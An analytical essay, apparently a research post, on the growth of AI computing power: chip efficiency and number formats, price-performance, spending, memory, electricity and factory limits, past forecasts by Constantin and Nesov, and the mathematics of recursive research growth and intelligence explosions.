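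The researchers also simulated a specialised AI chip on the 12-nanometre process. On average, it ran AI models 2.5 times as fast as the 7-nanometre A100 and trained them 2.2 times as fast. Compared with the 5-nanometre H100, it was 1.4 times as fast at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, though the H100 was faster at training BERT. These comparisons are optimistic because nobody had built the chip. They suggest that a better design can make up for a generation or two of transistor shrinking, but that this gets harder as the number of transistors on the competing chip grows.

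### What a dollar buys

A faster chip helps a developer less if it costs proportionally more. Epoch AI therefore estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold / total spending on them

Suppose customers buy 100 old chips for $30,000 each and 50 new ones, which are 2.5 times as fast, for $40,000 each. If an old chip provides 1 unit of performance, they get 100 + 125 = 225 units for $5 million. That is 45 units per million dollars, compared with 33 for the old chips alone and 62.5 for the new ones. Average performance per dollar therefore rises when customers switch to better chips, which can be well after a manufacturer announces them.

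Measured this way and adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent), a rate at which it would double every 1.7 years. But growth was only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while customers were mostly buying H100s. It then rose to roughly 100 per cent a year as they moved to Blackwell, which accounted for 79 per cent of spending by the last quarter of 2025.

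The 49 per cent figure therefore depends largely on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent a year, which is inside the interval but shows how much the result depends on how the trend line is drawn. If the next generation arrives late or Nvidia raises its prices, a few flat quarters could lower the trend considerably.

Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't change the score, so the measure leaves out much of what Dally counts as progress. It still captures some of that progress. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but offers 32 per cent more performance per dollar, presumably because Nvidia made it relatively faster at 4 bits. A developer who can move from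 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gains more than the 49 per cent.

Peak figures also assume that the arithmetic units are never idle. In his 2026 lecture, Dally said that six months of software tuning alone had made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on standard tests. A new chip may therefore fall well short of its peak for months after it goes on sale.

The prices are also hard to compare. Google and Amazon design many of their own chips, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the selling price, which includes a large profit margin. At these prices, by late 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times. An outside customer renting Google's chips would see a smaller difference. The inconsistency has a limited effect on the average because most of the spending went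 to Nvidia.

Even with these caveats, price-performance has grown much faster than transistor density. This is possible because silicon accounts for only a small part of an AI chip's price.

### Memory and communication

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves a single user, it uses each weight in only one multiplication. A model with 50 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes per second, so it needs 15 milliseconds to read the weights once. The 100 billion multiplications and additions would take only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

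Reading the user's question is much more efficient, because the chip can process all its tokens together. Operators also serve many users at once, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it reads a weight. But each conversation needs its own stored record, called the KV cache. This record becomes very large for AI agents, which may work through a task for hours. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving parts of it to slower memory to make room. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory, so no single balance of the two suits them all.

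Memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4. Hennessy's Stanford slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), compare generations of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Between the second generation and the seventh, 16-bit speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth about 12-fold. To keep the seventh-generation chip busy, a program has to do about 310 operations on each byte it reads, up from about 77 on the second.

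Recent evidence suggests that the gap matters less for new chips than these trends imply. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the amount of agentic work all the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, introduced for this purpose in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

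Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 80 per cent more agentic work than a year earlier. This is probably because manufacturers improved memory and communication faster than arithmetic. For example, Blackwell's links to other GPUs carry 1.8 terabytes per second, twice as much as the H100's, and Nvidia now connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet, whereas an H100 server held eight. This result covers only one year and depends on how the index weights the different parts of a chip. Still, the capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw operations per second, and it is closer to what matters if large numbers of AI agents do the research during a takeoff.

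### Which gains can recur

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Dally, unlike Epoch AI, expects future chips to go well below 4 bits, and notes that clever coding can store a number in less than one bit on average. Such coding helps with memory and data movement, but the chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. The scales also take up a larger share of the data as the numbers shrink. With the same 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number, so switching from a 4-bit format would shrink the data by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

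A different number format could help even with the same number of bits. If a chip stores the logarithms of numbers, it can multiply the numbers by adding their logarithms. In Dally's 4-bit example, the largest rounding error is 9 per cent for logarithmic numbers and 13 per cent for ordinary floating-point ones. Adding logarithmic numbers is awkward, though, and Dally says they haven't caught on because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

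More complex instructions could make chips only slightly more efficient. On the GPUs Nvidia was shipping in 2026, fetching and decoding instructions added only about 11 per cent to the energy of the arithmetic. Removing that overhead would raise efficiency by about a tenth, whereas complex instructions have already raised it more than tenfold. Sparsity could provide another factor of 2 if models still worked with one nonzero weight in every four, instead of two.

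Halving the number of bits twice more would multiply speed by between 4 and 16, depending on whether each halving doubles or quadruples it. With a factor of 2 from sparsity and 1.1 from instructions, the total gain would be roughly 9 to 35. The same three sources supplied a factor of 400 in the decade to 2022. If speed kept doubling every year, as it did before, the remaining gains would be used up in about three to five years. This estimate assumes that models still work with 1-bit numbers, which is doubtful.

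Other design changes could still improve efficiency somewhat. Nvidia's researchers built a small experimental chip on a 5-nanometre process that did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, against 9 trillion for the H100 in Dally's slides. The experimental chip used 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and ran at a very low voltage, so a full-size product is unlikely to achieve the whole tenfold gain. In a similar research chip, arithmetic used 47 per cent of the energy, and most of the rest went on moving, reading and writing data. Even if arithmetic used no energy, that chip's efficiency would not quite double.

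Packaging can keep adding chips and memory for some time, but this takes more silicon and electricity. Communication between chips is limited by distance, because an electrical signal weakens as it travels along a cable. At 200 gigabits per second it soon becomes too faint to read, which is why Nvidia packs its 72 GPUs so tightly. Faster links will need shorter cables or optical ones.

Nvidia's Rubin is an early test because, like Blackwell, it uses two large chips and 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 of two years earlier, a gain of about 27 per cent a year. Its 4-bit speed in training is nearly nine times its 16-bit speed, although the numbers are only a quarter as long. Nvidia is evidently designing more of the chip for 4-bit arithmetic, and the gain from doing so must also end once little of the chip is left to convert.

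Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford, concludes that the "easy gains" from chips designed for AI are largely used up. Dally agrees that the next step after 4-bit precision will be harder than the early ones, but still expects "a bunch of doublings". After a decade in which performance grew a thousandfold, the evidence fits a slowdown better than a sudden stop, with more of the remaining growth coming from memory, communication and packaging.

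Even at its fastest, progress in single chips fell far short of demand. Dally estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model grew about 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Better GPUs supplied a factor of 5,000, and developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by running more GPUs at once.

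## Buying more chips: spending, factories and electricity

Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, according to data from Epoch AI. Each dollar also bought about 2.5 times as much performance, so the total performance sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. Higher spending accounted for four of those doublings and better price-performance for the other 1.3. If transistor density had grown at TSMC's current pace of 6 per cent a year, it would have contributed less than a quarter of one doubling. The recent growth of AI computing power therefore came mostly from buying more hardware, so it could end for reasons that have little to do with physics.

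### Sales, installed stock and training runs

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, with other Epoch AI figures.

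| Quantity | Growth per year | Latest level (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | no figure |
| All AI chips sold so far | about 3× in 2025 | 20 million at the end of 2025 |
| Chips available to OpenAI | about 4× in 2024 and 2025 | 1.7 million at the end of 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× since August 2024 | 1.5 million in November 2026 |
| Computing used to train a frontier language model | 5× since 2020 | no figure |

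Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for this is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

The stock has grown faster than sales because of that earlier surge. Suppose sales were 1 unit in 2022, 6 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 37.5 in 2025. Not counting older chips, the stock at the end of each year would be 1, 7, 22 and 59.5. The stock would have grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, while sales grew 2.5-fold in both years. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate.

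The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The growth rate of such sites is uncertain because it is estimated from only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates within their likely errors, 90 per cent of the fitted rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

Training runs have grown faster still, by about fivefold a year, partly because developers let them run for longer. Their cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. But little is publicly known about the leading companies' training runs after early 2025, so it is less certain that the fivefold rate still holds.

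Developers can also increase their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share will reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

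### Price and quantity since 2024

Growth in the computing power sold is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. Using the rates above,

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

so spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year. This is only approximate, because the 2.5× starts in 2024 and the 1.49× in 2023, and the two use slightly different measures of performance.

The split is more even when both are measured over the same period. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending grew 1.76-fold a year and performance per dollar grew 1.67-fold. Nvidia's customers were switching to Blackwell chips, which temporarily made price-performance much more important than it had been in 2023. Part of the improvement in performance per dollar came from using more chips, since a Blackwell "GPU" contains two large chips instead of one.

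### If spending stopped growing

The computing power sold each year takes ln 100 / ln g years to grow a hundredfold, where g is the annual growth factor.

| What happens | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance both keep growing | 2.5× | 5 years |
| Spending stays flat and price-performance keeps growing | 1.49× | 11.5 years |
| Spending stays flat and price-performance slows to 10 per cent a year | 1.1× | 48 years |

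Transistor saturation matters most in the last case, where spending is flat. While spending grows by 70 per cent a year, losing most of the improvement in chips would slow compute growth from 2.5× to about 1.9× a year, and a hundredfold increase would take seven years instead of five. With flat spending, the same loss would add more than 36 years to the time a hundredfold increase takes.

Growth in the installed stock of computing power would slow more gradually than growth in sales. After the stock has grown 2.5× a year for a long period, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. If spending then froze but price-performance still improved by 49 per cent a year, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Even with no improvement in chips, it would grow 1.6-fold in the first year if the old chips stayed in use.

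### Capital

The five largest builders of data centres are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by 23 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The investment bank Jefferies expected spending to reach 92 per cent of cash flow in 2026, up from 41 per cent in 2023, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

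Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell in a year from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion by early 2026, even though its operations brought in 30 per cent more, The Next Web (2026) reports. Companies in this position need outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning increasingly to debt, share sales and leases.

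Raising outside money depends on investors' patience, which weakened in autumn 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. If a company's shares fall by a quarter, it has to issue a third more of them to raise the same amount.

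If the five companies spent only what their operations earn, spending would grow by 23 per cent a year instead of 70. With price-performance still improving by 49 per cent a year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take about seven and a half years. Losing outside funding would therefore slow growth considerably, but growth would remain well above the flat-spending case.

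Analysts expect spending to flatten after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. But these forecasts have a poor recent record. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The forecasts for later years may be flat mostly because analysts are reluctant to extrapolate.

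An article in The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction programme to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate bottleneck. Epoch AI's analysis came before the autumn falls, so it deserves somewhat less weight now.

### Memory, packaging and factories

AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, and only three companies supply most of it. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity (forecast reported by Android Authority, December 2026). AI companies could roughly double their share by outbidding phone and computer makers for the rest. If memory per unit of computing power stayed constant, demand growing at 2.5× a year would use up that doubling in nine months. After that, manufacturers would have to produce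 more memory, and they can't rely on increases in density, which doubles only about once a decade.

Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, needs its own factories. TSMC plans to make its biggest packages about 2.5 times as large by 2028, which will further strain packaging capacity. Chip output can still rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

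The factories that make the processors themselves have had spare capacity that AI could use. In 2025, a commenter on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production, and was taking up spare capacity as fast as packaging and memory allowed. That share can rise, but once AI uses most of the output, growth will depend on new factories. Epoch AI estimated that a major factory upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. TSMC has begun an expansion that *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls "unprecedented", but a factory planned now would probably not produce many chips before 2030.

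### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as New York State at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing power doubles every seven. The ratio of computing power to electrical power therefore rises by about 43 per cent a year, close to the 40 per cent by which chips become more energy-efficient each year.

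If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold. At that rate, it would rise from 30 gigawatts to roughly 300 by the end of 2029, more than half of average US electricity use. Utilities seem unlikely to be able to supply that much so soon.

Money would probably run out first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion. At that price, all the spending in Vanguard's chart from 2026 to 2029 would buy about 84 gigawatts, less than a third of the additional 270. Other companies also build data centres, and many data centres cost less than Huang's figure, but these two factors would have to more than triple the 84 gigawatts to reach 270. Electricity is also cheap compared with chips. On Ho and colleagues' figures for an H100, doubling the price of power would raise the combined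 cost of chip and electricity by only about 9 per cent, so developers can afford to pay extra for generators or remote sites.

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, even when money and power are available. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning the computing power and using it, as developers move from renting chips to building data centres and then to financing chip factories. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step therefore have to wait longer each time. These longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

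So far the delays have been shorter than that argument assumed. Its date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Even so, no site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

### The transistor cliff of 2023

In June 2023, Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030 and asked what this would do to AI. The essay broke down the computing used in training as

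training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of time that chips spend computing instead of waiting for data. Training already took months, and companies would not want to wait years for a model. That left faster chips and more of them.

Constantin thought memory would restrict both. DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while peak speed had grown 90,000-fold. Data movement already took up about two and a half months of a six-month training run at 60 per cent utilisation. If that time was to stay manageable, training compute could rise only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

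OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Training compute growing fivefold a year would have reached the threefold limit for 2030 in about eight months. The calculation was wrong because it applied the growth in one device's bandwidth to a whole training run. Each added chip has its own memory, so a cluster with ten times as many chips can read ten times as much data per second. Constantin also assumed that a model processes a fixed number of examples between updates. Developers can increase that number, which gives each chip more arithmetic to do each time it reads the weights.

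Other parts of the essay have held up well. Constantin noted that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling in 2011, and said that if training kept growing at its usual pace to 2030, models would need many more chips and cost far more, as has happened so far. Constantin also allowed for 100- to 1,000-fold growth by 2030 if engineers loosened the memory limit. The essay's mistake was to treat slow progress in a component as a limit on how many people would buy.

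### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, started from the amount people were buying. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, about 160 times the computing power. That is growth of 3.55× a year. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, so its cost was growing about 2.35-fold a year.
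2. At that rate it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which nobody would pay unless AI had become a "transformative commercial success".
3. Once funding stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4× a year.
4. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that at 1.4× a year takes 22 years, until 2050.

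With the newer estimate of 1.49×, the last step takes 19 years. Nesov also expected training text to run short. A model making the best use of a 2028 system could need 1,400 trillion tokens, while developers had disclosed datasets of about 40 trillion. They could repeat the text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition.

Several commenters thought the slowdown would be milder. One pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing the margins could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60 per cent, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter suggested that after the boom, chip production might grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of silicon 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.55-fold a year.

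Nesov reached the same figure by assuming that investment grows slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If AI investment follows a similar path after 2028, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Nesov expected this growth to be uneven, with bankruptcies in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower level.

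Hardware has kept to Nesov's trend so far. Abilene's planned capacity in 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. With 3.55-fold growth, the trend would reach 3.9 million a year later, close to what Meta plans for Hyperion. It would then reach about 15 million in 2028, but none of the sites that Epoch AI expects by April of that year is larger than Hyperion. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so to stay on the trend, developers would have to start building a site four times Hyperion's size very soon. They could instead spread a training run over several sites.

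The commercial condition looks easier to meet than it did in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. In the discussion of the essay, Nesov guessed that a product that is modestly useful to everyone might earn about $100 billion a year, like the existing technology giants, whereas AI that could do people's jobs would compete for tens of trillions of dollars in wages. Anthropic's revenue is already approaching the range where it starts to matter which of these AI turns out to be.

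Even very high revenue would not sustain the present growth in computing power for long. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests, it would have to rise 2.7-fold annually, to more than $7 trillion in 2029, to keep computing power growing fourfold a year. This assumes that price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year. Spending would then be around 6 or 7 per cent of the world economy, so unless AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then, computing power will be growing more slowly. A slowdown between 2028 and 2030 therefore seems likely, though growth of 1.8× a year is at least as plausible as Nesov's 1.4×.

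A commenter replying to Nesov described a worse possible outcome. Chip sales pay for research into better chips, so if spending stops growing, research budgets probably will too, and each further improvement may take more research than the last. Growth in price-performance could then slow from 1.49× towards 1.1× a year, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes decades. Nesov answered that such an effect had not been clearly visible in recent years, so it need not become important later. The commenter also allowed that sales of phones and other products might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving.

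## When better technology speeds up research: the mathematics of runaway growth

Each further improvement in chips tends to take more research than the last, so progress slows unless the research effort keeps growing. So far people have done this research, and their number grows slowly. If AI systems did it, better chips would supply more or faster researchers, who would improve chips sooner. This growth can become explosive or fade away, depending mainly on the returns to research, r. Explosive growth requires an r above 1. For transistors per chip, r was about 5 between 1971 and 2014, but at the current rate of density growth, it could easily be below 1.

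### Four years to infinity

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made the original argument in 1985. Its best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose 1996 wording Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes in full. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then computers become as able as people and take over. From that point, "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through their next two years of work in one, and the two years after that in six months:

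2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast, and only about a day of the four years remains. The next doubling takes 17 hours. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

The original calculation was slower and more careful. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that someone spends a fixed amount each year on machines that do computer science. Let C be the size of the research community, counting the machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

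dC/dt = spending × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × C

In the first equation, money buys additional machine researchers at the current price. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, and the constant 0.173 makes the cost halve every four years when C is 1.

Both quantities become infinite on a definite date. If each year's budget could buy a tenth of a human research community at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. It is 4.6 years away with ten times the budget and 21.5 years away with a tenth of it. A hundredfold difference in spending changes the time remaining by less than a factor of five.

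Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years very likely, but he did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He considered the critical assumption to be that the cost of computing would keep falling, since its fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

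### What the argument takes for granted

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which people questioned at once. In a November 1996 mailing-list reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Leitl (1996) denied that computing power was still doubling every two years and said it was "in the saturation zone already". That claim was premature by decades, but saturation was a reasonable thing to ask about.

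The argument also equates speed with ability. Walsh (2016) objects in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter makes a similar point with noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that no increase in speed can improve on. These are good objections to the idea that faster hardware automatically leads to unlimited intelligence. They have less force against Solomonoff's argument because it starts with machines that can already do research, and a competent researcher who works a thousand times as fast gets far more done without becoming any cleverer.

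Walsh doubts that AI will be good at improving AI in particular, and noted in 2016 that deep learning had not improved its own algorithms. Later evidence counts against this objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

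It matters a great deal that the computers do the research themselves rather than just serve as tools for people. In his later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so they can't copy the design. Moore's law would surely not run ten times as fast, because the engineers would still think at the same speed.

Finally, someone has to build each new generation of computers. Hutter notes that factories must manufacture the hardware however quickly its designers think, and Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements usually wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out how much such delays matter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he treats self-improvement as a series of steps and proves that a quantity becomes infinite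 on a definite date only if two conditions hold:

- The durations of all the steps add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the steps add up to infinity.

Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions, but Walsh gives an example that fails the second. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. They add up to 1, so the system never becomes more than twice as good as it was at the start.

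Manufacturing delays break the first condition. If no doubling can take less than three months, the ten doublings in Yudkowsky's series take 5¼ years instead of 4. With a one-year minimum, they take 11 years. Either way, growth settles into an ordinary exponential once the steps can't get any shorter. It could still accelerate if each step brought a larger percentage gain than the last, but it would never reach infinity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the steps can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's lithography machines, for example, is part of a feedback loop that he expects to take decades.

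### The law of research returns

Growth economists have a formula that lets research become harder as a technology advances:

dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of the technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. (Economists often write A for the technology and keep S for the number of scientists.) Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β

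The exponent λ describes how research progress scales with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of ¾, at which twice as many researchers make only 1.7 times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research produces half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good. Yudkowsky's series is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

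While people do the research, R grows for reasons that have little to do with S. The technology can then grow at a steady rate only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as S^β, which means that

growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology doubles each time research doubles. If r is 2 and research grows by 5 per cent a year, the technology grows by 10 per cent a year. This r is unrelated to the r in a logistic curve.

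Now let AI do the research, so that R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ / S^β = S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the technology improves. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same threshold. The appendix to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gives a simple example of the r = 1 case. Its equations make computing power proportional to knowledge and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially.

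Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes two years.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 13 years | 18 years |
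| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 49 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2,046 years | never |

With an r of 5, diminishing returns delay infinity by only about eight months. The speed also depends on λ. If λ were ¾ instead of 1, reaching infinity with the same r would take 5.9 years instead of 4.7.

Near the threshold, it would be hard to tell early on which path growth was following. The first two doublings take 3.8 years when r is 1.2 and 4.4 years when it is 0.8, even though growth goes to infinity in the first case and fades in the second. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for AI software between 1.2 and 1.9, which are close enough to the threshold to leave the outcome unclear.

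### Explosive growth with a ceiling

To give the technology a ceiling K, multiply the growth by (1 − S/K), as in a logistic curve. For Yudkowsky's case, with S starting at 1,

dS/dt = ¼ × S² × (1 − S/K)

where the ¼ makes the first doubling take two years if there is no ceiling. The table shows how many years S takes to reach various levels.

| Level of S | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
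|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 3.98 | never |
| 900 | 4.00 | 4.03 | never |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the technology takes more than three and a half years to reach nine times its starting level, then less than six months to reach 900 times that level. Its percentage growth rate peaks halfway to the ceiling, where it is high enough to double the technology in four days. The technology then levels off just below 1,000, but people living through the rise would still call it an explosion.

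With a ceiling of 10, the same feedback never makes growth faster than a doubling every 13 months. A ceiling therefore prevents a fast takeoff only if it is close to the starting point.

World population is an example of a low ceiling. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for part of that time its percentage growth rate was rising. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that population would become infinite in 2026. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites this as a warning against extrapolating accelerating growth, since demographers now expect population to flatten out at around 11 billion, less than seven times the 1900 level. The example shows that acceleration can't be assumed to last, but it is little evidence of where the ceiling for AI might be.

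The limit on hardware growth depends on what is growing. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. Transistor density can grow perhaps only two- to threefold in the ten years after TSMC's N2 process, while energy efficiency can reach roughly 200 times that of Nvidia's H100. An outward explosion is limited only by materials, energy and money, so its limit could be much higher.

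### Four decades of chip research

Chips are an unusually good test of the law because there are long records for both sides of it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then divided it by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year.

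Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. (This is equivalent to doubling every two years, or growing 41 per cent from one year to the next.) Sustaining that growth rate took 18 times as much research, so each researcher's contribution fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. Ideas then got harder to find at a rate of

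β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

and r is 1/0.2, or about 5. One can get nearly the same answer by counting doublings. Research effort doubled about four times in those 43 years, and transistor counts doubled more than 21 times. A different value of λ would change β in proportion and leave r where it was.

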